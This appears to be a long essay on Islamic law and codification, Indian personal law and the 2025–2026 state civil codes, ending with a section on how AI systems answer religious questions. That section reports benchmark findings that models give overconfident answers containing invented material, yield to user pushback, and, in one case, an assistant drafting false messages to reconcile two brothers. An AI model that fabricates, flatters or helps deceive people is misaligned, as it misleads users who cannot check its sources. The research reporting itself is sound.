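Hallaq's second premise may also overstate how much choice qadis had before codification. Even when the books recorded a dozen opinions, a qadi could not choose freely among them, because most later jurists practised taqlid, following the settled doctrine of their school. Hanafi jurists ranked opinions and normally put those in six books by al-Shaybani first. In a 1996 article, the legal scholar Mohammad Fadel argued that jurists valued taqlid and short manuals because these made legal outcomes predictable, much as a code does. Hallaq accepts that the manuals were among the nearest things to codification in pre-modern Islamic law, but he thinks the differences matter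 more.

Saudi Arabia is a modern test case because until recently its judges had no code for family law or contracts and were free to reinterpret the sources. According to Shaham, Layish and Frank Vogel, who wrote the most extensive study of Saudi law, both found that judges seldom used this freedom. They generally kept to the doctrine of the Hanbali school, and when that was not enough they followed senior judges and scholars. When the kingdom needed law on new subjects such as motor vehicles and social insurance, the kings issued between 100 and 200 ordinances and decrees. The sharia courts generally refused to enforce them, so the kings set up other tribunals that would.

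Saudi practice suggests that removing codes would not by itself make judges more flexible. But we cannot infer from one conservative kingdom how qadis behaved in medieval Damascus. The schools did give people some flexibility, since a Hanafi qadi could sometimes send a case to a Shafi'i colleague.

### Does Hallaq idealise the past?

In *Against Impossibility*, Anjum (2024) questions Hallaq's claim that the sharia died when the state destroyed the class of jurists. Anjum admires Hallaq's attack on Western scholars who treated the sharia as a museum piece, but finds this claim inconsistent with Hallaq's own description of the sharia as growing out of a whole society, in its markets, mosques and homes. If ordinary Muslims had sustained the law all along, Anjum asks, why can't they still carry it on? He also objects that Hallaq treats politics mainly as a threat to the law, although a legal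 order needs a political order to create and protect it.

Anjum points out that the eleventh-century jurist al-Juwayni also asked whether the sharia could survive if the conditions that produced its scholars disappeared. But al-Juwayni was considering a future danger, while Hallaq believes the loss has already happened.

Hallaq writes that sharia courts turned the disadvantage of the poor and weak into an advantage, and he praises the way Islamic law worked with local custom. But in Punjab, custom kept the daughters of landowners from inheriting. Hallaq's description of the courts may fit some towns well, but he presents it as generally true of societies from Morocco to Java over many centuries.

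In *Codification and Islamic Law* (2016), Anver Emon, a legal historian at Toronto, challenges the view that Islamic law is incompatible with codification. According to Islamic Law Blog's summary of his argument, *Is Sharīʿa Incompatible with the Modern Administrative State?* (2016), the two seem incompatible only to people who have in mind one narrow kind of state, a centralised bureaucracy. Most Muslims live under roughly that kind of state, so Emon's argument limits Hallaq's theory more than his description of the present.

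### Whether the rules changed

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: whether codification changed the rules, whether it ended the institution that produced them, and whether it made later change harder. Evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

Comparing a statute with the manuals shows whether the rules changed, and in Egypt they did. Hallaq notes that Egypt dropped the Sunni rule against favouring one heir by will without the others' consent, and adopted the Shia rule, which allows such a gift if it is no more than a third of the estate. If an Egyptian man leaves 2,400 pounds and is survived by a widow, a daughter and a full brother, the daughter gets 1,200 pounds under the old rule. Under the new rule, he can first leave her 800 by will. She also inherits half of the remaining 1,600, which brings her total to 1,600.

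In India, the Act of 1939 gave wives grounds for divorce that Hanafi courts had not recognised, while the Act of 1913 mostly restored what Hanafi jurists had taught about family endowments. So a statute can alter the jurists' rules or preserve them. Noel Coulson, an English historian of Islamic law, took the modern reforms as evidence that the sharia could still adapt. That is a reasonable reading of the rules, but it doesn't answer Hallaq and Layish, who mainly ask who now makes those rules.

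### Whether the jurists survived

The evidence concerns who trains and pays the jurists and whether anyone has to listen to them. In Egypt the state absorbed them, making al-Azhar a state university in 1961. The constitution has made the principles of the sharia the main source of legislation since 1980, but the Supreme Constitutional Court, whose judges are graduates of law faculties, decides whether a statute complies. The judges will strike down a law that conflicts with an indisputable rule of the Quran or the Prophet's sayings, but otherwise they leave the legislature free to choose. Shaham quotes the court's deputy chief justice as saying in 2006 that it sometimes asks al-Azhar for its opinion but that the answers are "merely advisory".

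Indian jurists lost their official posts in 1864 but kept more of their independence. Two years later, scholars founded the seminary at Deoband, which they ran on public donations, without government money. Muhammad Qasim Zaman, a historian of Muslim scholars in modern South Asia, argues in *The Ulama in Contemporary Islam* (2002) that these scholars have continued to adapt their tradition through commentaries and fatwas, citing Thanawi's work on divorce as an example. Thanawi and the muftis who answered questions by post are strong evidence against Hallaq's claim that the jurists became extinct "as a species", although the jurists did lose their connection to the courts.

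Shaham also draws on Zaman's finding that most Muslim scholars today do not oppose codification. When they call for an Islamic state, they usually mean one with a codified sharia, provided that they write the code and can go on interpreting the law on matters it does not cover. Hallaq sees such scholars as victims of codification. Their approval does not necessarily refute him, because one of Zaman's explanations for it is that people came to think of the sharia, through colonial-era codes, as a set of separate laws instead of a continuing discussion among jurists. That is very close to what Hallaq says went wrong. Ann Mayer, an American scholar of law in the Middle East, thinks only Muslims can decide whether a codified rule is still sharia.

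### Whether codes block change

Codified law can still change. Egypt has revised its divorce law several times since 1920, while Saudi scholars, working without a code, changed little on their own initiative. But codification determines who can change the law. An Egyptian mufti who is convinced that a rule is unjust has to persuade Parliament or the president, not just other muftis.

Judges can also change the law without waiting for jurists or legislators. After independence, Pakistan's Supreme Court relied directly on the Quran and the Prophet's sayings when it ruled on khul, a divorce in which the wife gives up her dower. The Privy Council had declined to rely directly on such texts in 1897. *The Reinvention of Sharī‘a under the British Raj* (2010), by Elisa Giunchi, finds that Pakistan's legal reforms emphasized religious texts, as colonial officials had. Yet her review of cases suggests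 that the old flexibility can still be found in legal practice.

Some Saudi scholars tried to design a code that judges could help revise. Muhammad bin Jubayr, a former president of the kingdom's administrative court, suggested that scholars from all the Sunni schools compile one. A judge who thought the code would produce an injustice could depart from it, and a higher authority would review his decision. If the reviewers agreed with him, his ruling would become part of the code.

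Most senior Saudi scholars rejected codification altogether. Some said it would reduce judges to "typewriters". Opponents also warned that scholars had lost their part in making law wherever governments had tried it. Vogel predicted that change might come suddenly if the kingdom delayed reform too long. The king enacted a personal status law by decree in 2022 and a civil code in 2023.

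## Why does religious personal law persist in India?

Since 1950, India's Parliament has had the power to replace the religious family laws of British India with a single code. Instead, it rewrote Hindu law and left Muslim law mostly unchanged, so an Indian's rights in marriage and inheritance still depend largely on religion. A few states have begun to pass their own common codes, but only one is known to be in force.

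### The Hindu statutes of 1955 and 1956

B. R. Ambedkar, the law minister who had chaired the drafting of the Constitution, resigned in 1951, partly because conservatives in Parliament had stalled his bill for a single Hindu code. Jawaharlal Nehru's government later split the code into four Acts, on marriage, succession, guardianship, and adoption and maintenance. The Hindu Marriage Act came into force on 18 May 1955, according to a judgment on Indian Kanoon. It banned polygamy and let either spouse seek a divorce. The Hindu Succession Act of 1956 gave a man's widow, mother, sons and daughters equal shares of his separate property.

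In the earlier example, a man left 2,400 rupees, a widow, a daughter and a brother. If he was a Hindu and the money was his separate property, the widow and daughter now took 1,200 rupees each and the brother took nothing.

These Acts were codes in the strict sense, since they overrode Hindu texts and customs on every subject they covered. But Parliament kept much of the colonial law. Sons still became co-owners of ancestral property at birth under the Mitakshara, and daughters did not until 2005. A husband or wife could still sue for restitution of conjugal rights, as Rukhmabai's husband had. Where the Marriage Act allowed custom, it had to pass much the same test British judges had used. Sikhs, Jains and Buddhists stayed under Hindu law.

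Parliament also extended colonial Muslim law to parts of India where it had not applied. In the lower house, a minister introduced an "extremely simple" bill that covered several personal-law Acts, including those of 1937 and 1939 on Muslim personal law and divorce (Lok Sabha, 1959).

### Article 44

Article 44 of the Constitution directs the state to "endeavour to secure for the citizens a uniform civil code". It is a directive principle, a goal for governments that no court can enforce.

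When the Constituent Assembly debated a uniform civil code in November 1948, both sides argued from colonial history. Several Muslim members wanted to exempt personal law. Naziruddin Ahmad, one of them, said that the British had not dared to interfere with it in 175 years and that the new state should not take the power to do so all at once. K. M. Munshi, a Hindu lawyer from Bombay, answered that British rule and British courts had encouraged Indians to think of personal law as part of religion, and that they should outgrow the idea. Ambedkar pointed out that many Muslims had followed local or "Hindu" rules of inheritance until the 1930s, so the sharia had not always governed them. He also suggested that Parliament might begin with a code that bound only people who chose it.

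Ambedkar was right about the history, as the Khojas and the Punjabi landowners show. But many Muslims had campaigned for the 1937 Act because they did not want to live under custom, so this history doesn't show that Muslims in 1948 cared little about the sharia. Ahmad's history was weaker, because the British had repeatedly interfered with Muslim law, for instance when the Privy Council struck down family endowments, though they seldom admitted to changing it.

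### The Bombay ruling of 1951

In 1946 the province of Bombay made bigamy a crime for Hindus, punishable by up to seven years in prison. Once the Constitution took effect, men charged under this law argued that it violated their fundamental rights. The Bombay High Court rejected their case in *The State Of Bombay vs Narasu Appa Mali* (1951). The chief justice, M. C. Chagla, came from a Khoja family.

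The men's lawyers said that a Hindu needs a son to make offerings for his soul, so he may need a second wife. Chagla replied that Hinduism also lets a man adopt a son. The lawyers also said that the Act singled out Hindus, since Muslim men could still marry more than one wife. Chagla held that a state may reform society one community at a time and may consider whether each is ready.

One of the lawyers, Mr Shah, then argued that the Constitution had already abolished Muslim polygamy, so Bombay had no reason to leave Muslims out. The Constitution voids all "laws in force" that conflict with fundamental rights, and he said polygamy did so because it treats women worse than men. Chagla admitted that this argument was attractive, because he saw no reason why fundamental rights should override statutes but not personal law. But the Constitution's definition of law mentions "custom or usage" and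 not personal law, and Chagla wrote that custom is a "deviation from personal law and not personal law itself". A British statute of 1915 had listed the two separately. Chagla concluded that the Constitution's drafters, who had this statute as a model, had left personal law out on purpose.

Colonial courts had also treated custom as an exception to the law in the books. Under Chagla's reading, however, a judge could now strike down a village's custom for violating equality, but not a rule from the Hidaya. The other judge, P. B. Gajendragadkar, protected both from such challenges. He reasoned that personal law came from scripture and not from any legislature, which overlooks how much of it had come from Macnaghten's textbooks and the Privy Council.

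The Supreme Court has never overruled the decision, though in 2018 one of its judges, D. Y. Chandrachud, called for it to be reconsidered in detail. LiveLaw's *The 1951 Bombay HC Judgments That Unleashed A Genie And A Ghost* reports his view that shielding personal law from review denies the primacy of the Constitution.

### Shah Bano

Shah Bano, a Muslim woman from Indore, had been married for more than forty years when her husband, a lawyer, made her leave their home in 1975. She asked a magistrate for maintenance under the Code of Criminal Procedure, which required a husband with sufficient means to support a wife or divorced wife who could not support herself. Her husband then divorced her and said that under Muslim law he owed her nothing after the waiting period of about three months. The High Court awarded her 179 rupees a month, and he appealed.

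In April 1985 five judges of the Supreme Court ruled for her. They could have relied only on the Code, which applies to people of every religion, but they also held that the Quran requires a man to provide for a wife he divorces. They cited the verses directly after the one the widow from Rangoon had relied on. Unlike the Privy Council in the widow's case, they read scripture for themselves. They also regretted that Article 44 had remained a dead letter.

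Many Muslims protested, led by the All India Muslim Personal Law Board, a body of scholars and community leaders formed in the early 1970s to defend personal law. Shah Bano gave up her claim in an open letter. Rajiv Gandhi's government first defended the judgment and then passed the Muslim Women (Protection of Rights on Divorce) Act, 1986. It required a husband to make "a reasonable and fair provision" for his former wife within the waiting period. If she could not support herself afterwards, her relatives had to maintain her, and if they could not, the state's waqf board had to pay.

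The Act was widely seen as a surrender, but in 2001 the Supreme Court upheld it by interpreting it in the wife's favour. The judges said the husband must pay within the waiting period, but must pay enough to provide for her future. In 2024 the court held that a divorced Muslim woman may also claim maintenance under the ordinary Code. Muslim women thus recovered most of what Parliament had seemed to take away, while Muslim law kept its separate statute.

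### Instant triple talaq

The Supreme Court of India's *Shayara Bano versus Union of India and others* (2017) sets out three ways a Hanafi husband can divorce his wife. In the form jurists most approve of, he pronounces the divorce once and then abstains from sex for about three months, during which he can change his mind. In the next, he pronounces it three times, a month apart, and can take back the first two. In the third, talaq-e-biddat or instant triple talaq, he pronounces it three times at once and the marriage ends immediately.

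Rizwan Ahmad of Allahabad used the third form in October 2015 to divorce Shayara Bano, his wife of fourteen years, by written deed. He enclosed 10,151 rupees for her dower and 5,500 for the waiting period. He had first sued for restitution of conjugal rights, but dropped the suit after she accused him of beating her, drugging her and demanding a car and cash from her parents. Bano asked the Supreme Court to declare the divorce void.

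British judges had enforced triple divorces. In the Bombay case of 1905, Batchelor called them good in law though bad in theology. The Privy Council followed the same principle in 1932 in *Rashid Ahmad v. Anisa Khatun*. A man had pronounced a triple divorce, then lived with his wife for another fifteen years and had five children with her. The judges held that his words had ended the marriage, so neither she nor the children could inherit.

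The five judges of 2017 set the practice aside by three votes to two, but the three did not agree on a reason.

Rohinton Nariman, with U. U. Lalit, held that the 1937 Act enforced triple talaq by requiring courts to apply Muslim law. The practice was therefore part of a statute, which judges can review. He struck it down as "manifestly arbitrary" because a man could end a marriage on a whim with no attempt at reconciliation. This reasoning meant he did not have to overrule the Bombay ruling.

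Kurian Joseph disagreed, holding that the Act only required courts to apply the sharia, so they had to determine what the sharia was. SCC Online's *2017 SCC Vol. 9 October 21, 2017 Part 1* (2017) summarises his reasoning that Hanafi jurists treat triple talaq as lawful but sinful, and that it conflicts with the Quran. He also relied on a 2002 Supreme Court decision that had already found it "bad in both theology and law", nearly a word-for-word reversal of Batchelor's phrase.

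Chief Justice J. S. Khehar and Justice S. Abdul Nazeer dissented. According to Manupatra (2017), Khehar agreed that the question needed a fresh examination despite the Privy Council's ruling. But he concluded that a practice Hanafis had followed for so long was part of their faith, that personal law was not state action, and that Parliament should change it.

None of the five judges simply followed the Privy Council, though Khehar came closest in result. Joseph's opinion is the most awkward for critics of colonial law, because he rejected a colonial precedent by placing the Quran above the jurists, as Roy had placed Manu above later authorities. Hanafi jurists had knowingly held that an act could be sinful and still legally valid, and Syed Mahmood had defended the same distinction in the law of pre-emption. But the rule Joseph set aside had left women without a home or an income overnight,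 and several Muslim countries had already abandoned it.

In 2019 Parliament made it a crime for a Muslim man to pronounce instant triple talaq, punishable by up to three years in prison, although the pronouncement has no legal effect. Supporters say men would otherwise keep using it against wives who don't know the law. Critics reply that a husband in prison cannot pay maintenance, and that a Hindu who deserts his wife commits no similar crime.

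### The state codes

Under the Constitution, both Parliament and state assemblies can legislate on family law, though a state law that conflicts with a national one needs the President's assent. The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), the Hindu nationalist party that leads India's government, has promised a uniform civil code for decades and is now pursuing it through the states. Geo News' *Modi-led Indian govt pushes wider rollout of polarising civil code* (2026) quotes the home minister, Amit Shah, as confident that all 21 states governed by the BJP-led alliance will have a code by 2029. *Central UCC unlikely, 21 states to adopt Uttarakhand model* (Nair, 2026) reports that officials may drop the idea of a national draft and use Uttarakhand's code as the template.

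| State | Latest reported position |
|---|---|
| Uttarakhand | In force since January 2025 |
| Gujarat | Passed 24 March 2026, assent 17 September, awaiting the state's notification in October |
| Assam | Passed, assent reported in early October 2026 |
| Madhya Pradesh | Passed 21 July 2026, awaiting assent in September |
| Rajasthan | Bill introduced by September 2026 |
| Maharashtra | Public hearings in November 2026 |

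Geo News counted at least four states as having implemented a uniform civil code by mid-September, but only Uttarakhand's was then in force. Goa has had a common family law for much longer because it kept the Portuguese civil code after India took the territory in 1961, so India's oldest "uniform" code is also colonial. *The Central Government Is Set To Implement The Uniform Civil Code* (Sehgal, 2026) covers the news about Rajasthan, and *UCC panel hearing on Saturday in Mumbai* (Hindustan Times, 2026) covers Maharashtra.

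Gujarat's code is fairly typical. Kshatriya (2026), in *Gujarat UCC Bill gets President Murmu’s assent*, explains that couples may still marry by a Muslim nikah, a Hindu saptapadi or any other customary ceremony. But the man must be at least 21 and the woman at least 18, neither may have a living spouse, and they must register the marriage. When someone dies without a will, the first heirs are the spouse, children and parents. The Hindustan Times' *After Uttarakhand, Gujarat and Assam UCC Bills cleared by President Murmu* (2026) reports that the Gujarat and Assam laws both give sons and daughters equal property rights.

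Suppose a Hanafi man leaves 2,400 rupees, a widow, a son and a daughter. Under Muslim law the widow gets 300, the son 1,400 and the daughter 700. If a code divides the money equally, as the Hindu Succession Act does, each gets 800, so the daughter gains 100 rupees and the widow 500. But critics of Uttarakhand's code point out that it removes the Muslim rule that a person can leave no more than a third of their estate by will, so a father who dislikes the new shares can leave everything to his son.

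The codes also regulate couples who live together without marrying. In Gujarat they must submit a joint statement to a registrar and report it if they separate. In *Mandatory Live-In And Marriage Registration, Judicial Divorce, Polygamy Ban*, Gangajaliwale (2026) reports that a married man in Madhya Pradesh who enters such a relationship would face five years in prison. No religion's personal law contained such a register, and according to Nair, Uttarakhand did not take the idea from the national Law Commission's work, though it took several others.

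All this leaves out the Scheduled Tribes, communities that the Constitution lists for special protection. Gujarat's code excludes them, and the president of the BJP in Madhya Pradesh said his state's bill would not affect tribal customs either.

The courts are considering several related cases. People in Uttarakhand challenged the state's code in its High Court in early 2025, partly on grounds of privacy and religious freedom. Mehta (2026), in *'Muslim Inheritance Challenge May Hinge On Sabarimala Verdict'*, describes Supreme Court petitions against the smaller shares that Muslim women inherit under the 1937 Act. The judges indicated in September that the petitions may have to wait for a nine-judge ruling on religious freedom, in a case that arose from a dispute about women's entry to the Sabarimala temple in Kerala. Bar & Bench expects that ruling by 18 December 2026 (*Supreme Court likely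 to pronounce verdict in Sabarimala reference case*).

### The case for one code and the case against

Supporters of a common civil code argue that a woman's share of her father's estate should not depend on his religion. The code would end polygamy, give sons and daughters the same share, and send every divorce to a civil court. Supporters also claim that it would promote national integration and simplify the legal system (Jethmalani, 2026, *Is UCC A Majoritarian Exercise Or National Necessity, asks Mahesh Jethmalani*). They can add that Muslims already live under the same criminal law as everyone else, and that the British replaced Islamic criminal law long before India had a parliament.

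Opponents say that marriage and inheritance are part of a Muslim's religious duty, while the penalty for theft, for most people, no longer is. They also distrust the motives of a Hindu nationalist government. During the debate in Madhya Pradesh, the chief minister led his party in chanting "Jai Shri Ram", a Hindu slogan, according to IANS's *MP Assembly passes Uniform Civil Code Bill amid opposition protests* (2026). In the same debate, Arif Masood, a Congress member, asked for Muslims to have the same exemption as the tribes.

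Supporters of a code cannot easily answer Masood's request by their own reasoning. If the reason for a code is equality for women, a tribal daughter needs it as much as a Muslim one. If respect for a community's customs justifies exempting the tribes, supporters have to explain why it does not also justify exempting Muslims. They can point out that the Constitution specially protects some tribal customs, but this does not show that the exemption is fair to the women it leaves out.

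Reform from within has a mixed record. Thanawi's work on divorce shows that Muslim scholars could change a harsh rule, and Muslim women brought the case against triple talaq. But the Personal Law Board opposed them in court, even though it accepted that the practice was sinful. In 2018 the Law Commission said that a uniform code was neither necessary nor desirable at that stage and recommended removing discrimination from each community's law separately.

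Colonial history doesn't settle the matter for either side. Munshi's argument that British courts helped to make personal law "religious" is sound, but a Muslim may sincerely value a rule regardless of its origin. The East India Company's promise of 1772 also doesn't bind India's democratic parliament.

### Why a badge is hard to give up

Few Indian Muslims are polygamous. In the National Family Health Survey of 2019–21, 1.9 per cent of married Muslim women said that their husband had another wife, compared with 1.3 per cent of married Hindu women, whose husbands could not legally have one. Polygamy is nevertheless hard to abolish, which suggests that people defend personal law not only because they use it.

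The Personal Law Board's conduct in 2017 suggests a different explanation. It told the Supreme Court that it would advise men not to use triple talaq, but denied that the judges could forbid it. The Board was mainly defending the community's right to decide. Once people see a rule as part of that right, a Muslim woman who calls it unjust may well be correct, but her neighbours can accuse her of helping the community's opponents. Shah Bano gave up her maintenance under that kind of pressure.

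Hindu conservatives also resisted the reforms of the 1950s, and the men in the Bombay bigamy case complained that the state had picked on their community. But most members of Parliament were Hindus, so the reforms were harder to present as imposed by outsiders. Muslims, by contrast, are a minority in Parliament and in every state that has passed a code. Snouck Hurgronje had raised much the same objection to the French code for Algeria.

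The dispute also continues because Parliament reformed only Hindu law. This let Hindu nationalists present Muslim law as a privilege, and their attacks gave Muslims more reason to defend it as it stood. Governments that wanted Muslim votes then preferred to wait for Muslims to ask for reform, much as the British had.

Some Muslim women want Muslim law codified, rather than left as it is or replaced by a common code. Outlook India's *Supreme Court Seeks Centre Response on Muslim Polygamy Ban Plea* (2026) reports that Zakia Soman, an activist who took part in the triple talaq case, has asked the Supreme Court to ban Muslim polygamy and have personal laws codified. Her proposal would keep a separate law for Muslims, but Parliament would have to enact it, and its drafters would have to choose among the jurists' opinions, as happened with Jinnah's Act in 1913.

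## Do AI systems treat religious traditions as fixed texts?

People now ask religious questions to general chatbots such as ChatGPT and specialised ones such as GitaGPT, QuranGPT and Text With Jesus. Some of these systems give one confident answer where scholars have long disagreed, while others explain the disagreement and refer the user to a scholar. The response depends a lot on how the user phrases the question. Most of the evidence comes from tests on Islamic law, and much of it concerns models that have since been replaced.

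### How a tradition enters a system

A language model first learns from a huge amount of text, much of it from the web. If Hanafi websites outnumber Maliki ones, the model learns more Hanafi law, even though nobody decided it should. Many specialised assistants also use retrieval. A program searches a chosen collection for the passages closest to the user's question, and the model writes its answer from them. *Viveka-Insight* (2026) describes a collection containing the complete works of one Hindu teacher, Swami Vivekananda.

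Developers can also train a model on written principles. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model judges answers against a list of principles, and developers use those judgments to train it. Finally, a separate program can check answers against rules written in code.

| Route | What people select | Who can revise it |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Websites and books, often without regard to school or sect | The developer, by training again |
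| Retrieval | A collection of scriptures, rulings or commentaries | Whoever runs the assistant, by changing the collection |
| Written principles | A few values and their wording | The developer, by rewriting them and retraining |
| Coded rules | Conditions that a program can test | Whoever controls the code |

A user can ask for a different reading, but the request changes only that conversation. Scholars of the tradition have no say in the system itself unless the developer invites them.

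### What fifteen Hindus in Bangladesh said

For *Generative AI Alignment with Hinduism's Theological Plurality and Sacred Representation*, Das, Kundu and colleagues (2026) interviewed fifteen practising Bangladeshi Hindus between June 2024 and April 2026 about how they used AI in their religious lives. The ten men and five women were aged 25 to 63 and came from a range of castes and occupations.

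Many of them found AI useful. A 52-year-old woman who had never studied the scriptures asked AI which verses applied to her troubles at the office, and called it "kind of like a bridge". A 31-year-old man said that caste rules barred him from touching certain scriptures because he was not a Brahmin. He used AI "like a loophole" to learn what was in them. Another man thought AI images could help with meditation, since few devotees can paint the deity they picture.

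Several participants complained that AI reduced many Hindu traditions to one, which the researchers call "flattening". One man found that the answers favoured popular stories about gods in human form and gave much less space to Advaita, a school of philosophy that regards the self and a formless ultimate reality as one. He suspected that the systems were following popular devotion. If so, they may have given a fairly accurate picture of what most Hindus practise. A woman pointed out that a Sanskrit word can have several layers of meaning, but that AI "often chooses one interpretation and presents it as definitive". When another participant asked ChatGPT about Ramthakur, a Bengali saint, it told her about the god Rama.

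Answers about caste could change with the wording of the question. One man received what he called a "textbook answer", that caste depends on a person's qualities and duties, and said people in Bangladesh do not experience it that way. Some participants worded the question differently and got an answer that treated caste as a matter of birth. A system that changes its account to suit the questioner isn't treating the tradition as fixed, but this is little better if the questioner wants support for a prejudice.

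Das and colleagues recruited people through personal contacts, Facebook groups and community visits, and they don't claim that their findings apply to Hindus in general. They studied people's experiences and did not test the systems, so the interviews can't show how often any of these errors occurs. The interviews also span several generations of models, and a newer model may well identify Ramthakur correctly.

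### Hindu ethics as computer code

Madan (2025), in *ArGen*, tried to turn Hindu principles into rules that a machine can check. His example is a medical information assistant guided by ahimsa (not doing harm), dharma (duty) and helpfulness, which he derives from texts such as the Bhagavad Gita. The training works roughly like this:

1. The assistant writes several answers to the same question.
2. Another language model scores each answer against the principles.
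3. A program applies coded policies, with names such as "dharma_scope_check", and adjusts the scores.
4. The training algorithm makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely in future.

If someone asks the assistant which shares to buy, it should decline, because its duty is limited to medicine. Madan reports a 70.9 per cent improvement over the original model in keeping to its subject.

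Dharma here mostly means staying on the topic of health, though it is a far wider idea in the Sanskrit treatises. A hospital could write the same rule without drawing on the Gita. The result shows that a model can learn a boundary, but it is little evidence that the model has learned Hindu ethics. Madan presents the assistant as an illustration of his method, not as an argument for one ethical system. He also cites Kush Varshney's proposal to use the Hindu idea of duties that depend on context, which would be much harder to reduce to a single check.

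One clear advantage of Madan's approach is that a critic who can read the code can see exactly what "dharma" means in it and object to that definition. Nobody can do this with a preference that a model learned in training.

*Spiritual-LLM* (2025), a project on mental-health support inspired by the Gita, grades answers from 1 to 5 against a list of key teachings and a reference answer. An answer based on a different but respectable reading of the Gita could lose marks for departing from the reference.

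### Which school's answer?

AI systems are easier to test on Islamic law, because jurists recorded their disagreements school by school. For example, the schools disagree about whether Muslims may hold a funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere. The Prophet did so for the ruler of Abyssinia. Hanafi and Maliki jurists treat this as a privilege of the Prophet alone, while Shafi'i and Hanbali jurists take it as a precedent for everyone.

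For *Sacred or Synthetic?* (2025), Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues collected 120 questions of this kind, with an answer for each of the four schools in English and Arabic. They told each model which school to follow. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, did best, but only 46 per cent of its English answers and 28 per cent of its Arabic ones were fully correct. In English, it was right 56 per cent of the time for the Hanafi school and 37 per cent for the Maliki. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had a similar gap, at 50 and 34 per cent. Atif and colleagues suspect the gap exists because the web contains more Hanafi material.

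Those scores are probably out of date. *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models early in 2026, and the best, Gemini 3 Flash, answered 89 per cent of the questions on Islamic law correctly. But the questions were multiple-choice, which makes them easier than questions a model has to answer in its own words.

They also asked 800 questions without naming a school. Each question had four answers, each correct in a different school, so a model with no preference would choose each school's answer about a quarter of the time. Gemini 3 Flash came very close. GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali answer 35.6 per cent of the time, and models built for Arabic chose the Hanafi answer 32 to 33 per cent of the time. More accurate models tended to be more balanced, with some exceptions.

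The figures for particular models need some caution. Abdelaal and colleagues report that, after correcting for the number of models tested, only Claude Opus 4.5 showed a statistically significant preference. But if GPT-5.1 really chose one school in 35.6 per cent of 800 answers, that is far more than chance would explain.

The models also had to reply with a single letter, so a model that would normally explain all four positions could not. The test therefore shows which school a model picks when forced to choose, not what a user would read. All the rulings came from one encyclopedia, which leaves out many minority opinions within each school, so the test distinguishes between the schools but treats each as having one settled answer.

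### Answering without knowing

A jurist who is unsure is supposed to say so. Atif and colleagues quote a proverb that whoever says "I don't know" has amassed half of knowledge. They asked the models 48 of their questions in both Arabic and English, told them to admit any doubt, and warned them that a mistake would send them to jail. Gemini 2.0 Flash declined 90 per cent of the Arabic questions but only 20 per cent of the English ones, a much larger difference than its accuracy in the two languages would justify. In English, GPT-4o answered every question and was wrong about 45 per cent of the time. These models are old, and newer ones may behave quite differently.

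Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *IslamicLegalBench*, found much the same overconfidence in nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. They drew 718 questions from 38 books, including the Fatawa Alamgiri, across seven schools of Islamic law. GPT-5 did best, with 68 per cent correct, but about 21 per cent of its answers contained invented or false material. Each model declined fewer than 4 per cent of the questions.

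The test mostly measures knowledge of books. It has 267 questions on whether a named work discusses a topic and only five that require comparing jurists' opinions. GPT-5 got three of those five right with worked examples and one without, but five questions are too few to judge how well it handles disagreement among jurists. Some questions cover articles of the Mecelle, so the Ottoman code is now used to test AI systems on Islamic law.

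Elmahjub and colleagues also included 51 questions that contained a false assumption. One referred to the eight conditions that Abu Hanifa set for a contract in which the buyer pays now for goods delivered later. He set six, but Llama 4 Maverick listed eight. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro challenged about 92 per cent of the false assumptions, while the weakest model, GPT-OSS-120B, accepted 86 per cent of them. Inventing a condition is a different error from treating a tradition as a fixed text, but a user who can't check the books may not be able to tell which error a model has made.

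### A genuine saying and two brothers

A model given authentic texts may still apply them badly. *JaleesBench* (Kadous and Olsen, 2026) tested Ansari, an Islamic assistant that uses retrieval, against seven general models on 140 everyday dilemmas. The themes came from a thirteenth-century collection by Nawawi, the scholar whom Syed Mahmood cited on pre-emption. After the user had pushed back once, two other AI models scored the advice from −1 (harmful) to +1 (excellent).

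Ansari scored 0.48, while Gemini 3.5 Flash, the model it runs on, scored −0.26. But when Kadous and Olsen gave both a one-page guide to good counsel, Gemini scored 0.70 and Ansari 0.66. On this test, adding a page of instructions improved Gemini's score at least as much as building it into a specialised assistant with its own collection of texts.

In one dilemma, a user wants to reconcile two estranged brothers by falsely telling each that the other has spoken affectionately of him. Ansari found a genuine saying of the Prophet that permits an untruth to make peace between people. It called the plan "highly praised" and wrote the false messages. Gemini, with the guide, refused and suggested truthful messages instead. Kadous and Olsen class Ansari's answer as harmful because it misapplied a real text.

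Some jurists would have disagreed with them, since Muslim scholars have long debated whether that saying allows an outright lie or only a carefully ambiguous remark. Kadous and Olsen hoped to avoid scholarly disputes by choosing Nawawi's collection, which Muslims of different schools accept, but they don't seem to have avoided this one.

The user's next message often affected the results as well. Ansari's score fell by 0.60 when users complained that the assistant was judging them and said everyone thought their plan was fine. When users cited a misquoted ruling, several of the stronger models checked it and gave better advice than before.

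### Explaining the disagreement

An AI system can reasonably give a single answer to some religious questions. *SAHM* (2026), a test of Islamic finance in Arabic, found significant disagreement among jurists on only 14.4 per cent of its questions, though the share was 22 per cent for questions about zakat, the obligatory alms. Where jurists disagree, the test accepts any legitimate ruling.

Some evidence also suggests that chatbots can describe such disagreements. For *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research*, Akbar, Hussain and colleagues (2026) had people in Australia and Britain ask chatbots of their choice about Islam. When asked whether Islam allows music, the chatbots variously described it as forbidden, allowed under certain conditions, or acceptable for spiritual purposes in the Sufi tradition. DeepSeek tended to be stricter and more certain than ChatGPT or Gemini. But the question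 included an instruction to "explain different opinions", so the answers show only that chatbots can do this when asked.

A simpler question, about what breaks the state of purity needed for prayer, provides better evidence. Some answers explained that schools of Islamic law disagree about whether eating camel meat or touching a woman breaks it. Claude and Gemini generally gave more of this detail than ChatGPT and DeepSeek, which simplified, though even here some participants may have asked for more detail. Akbar and colleagues also found that the systems often mentioned several views without naming the scholars who held them, which makes the disagreement hard to research further.

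When a user said he was confused by scholars' conflicting opinions, the systems consistently recommended following one qualified scholar and not searching for a convenient fatwa. This conventional advice is usually sound, but a wife trapped in the kind of marriage Thanawi wrote about might need another school's rule, and would have to find a scholar willing to consider it.

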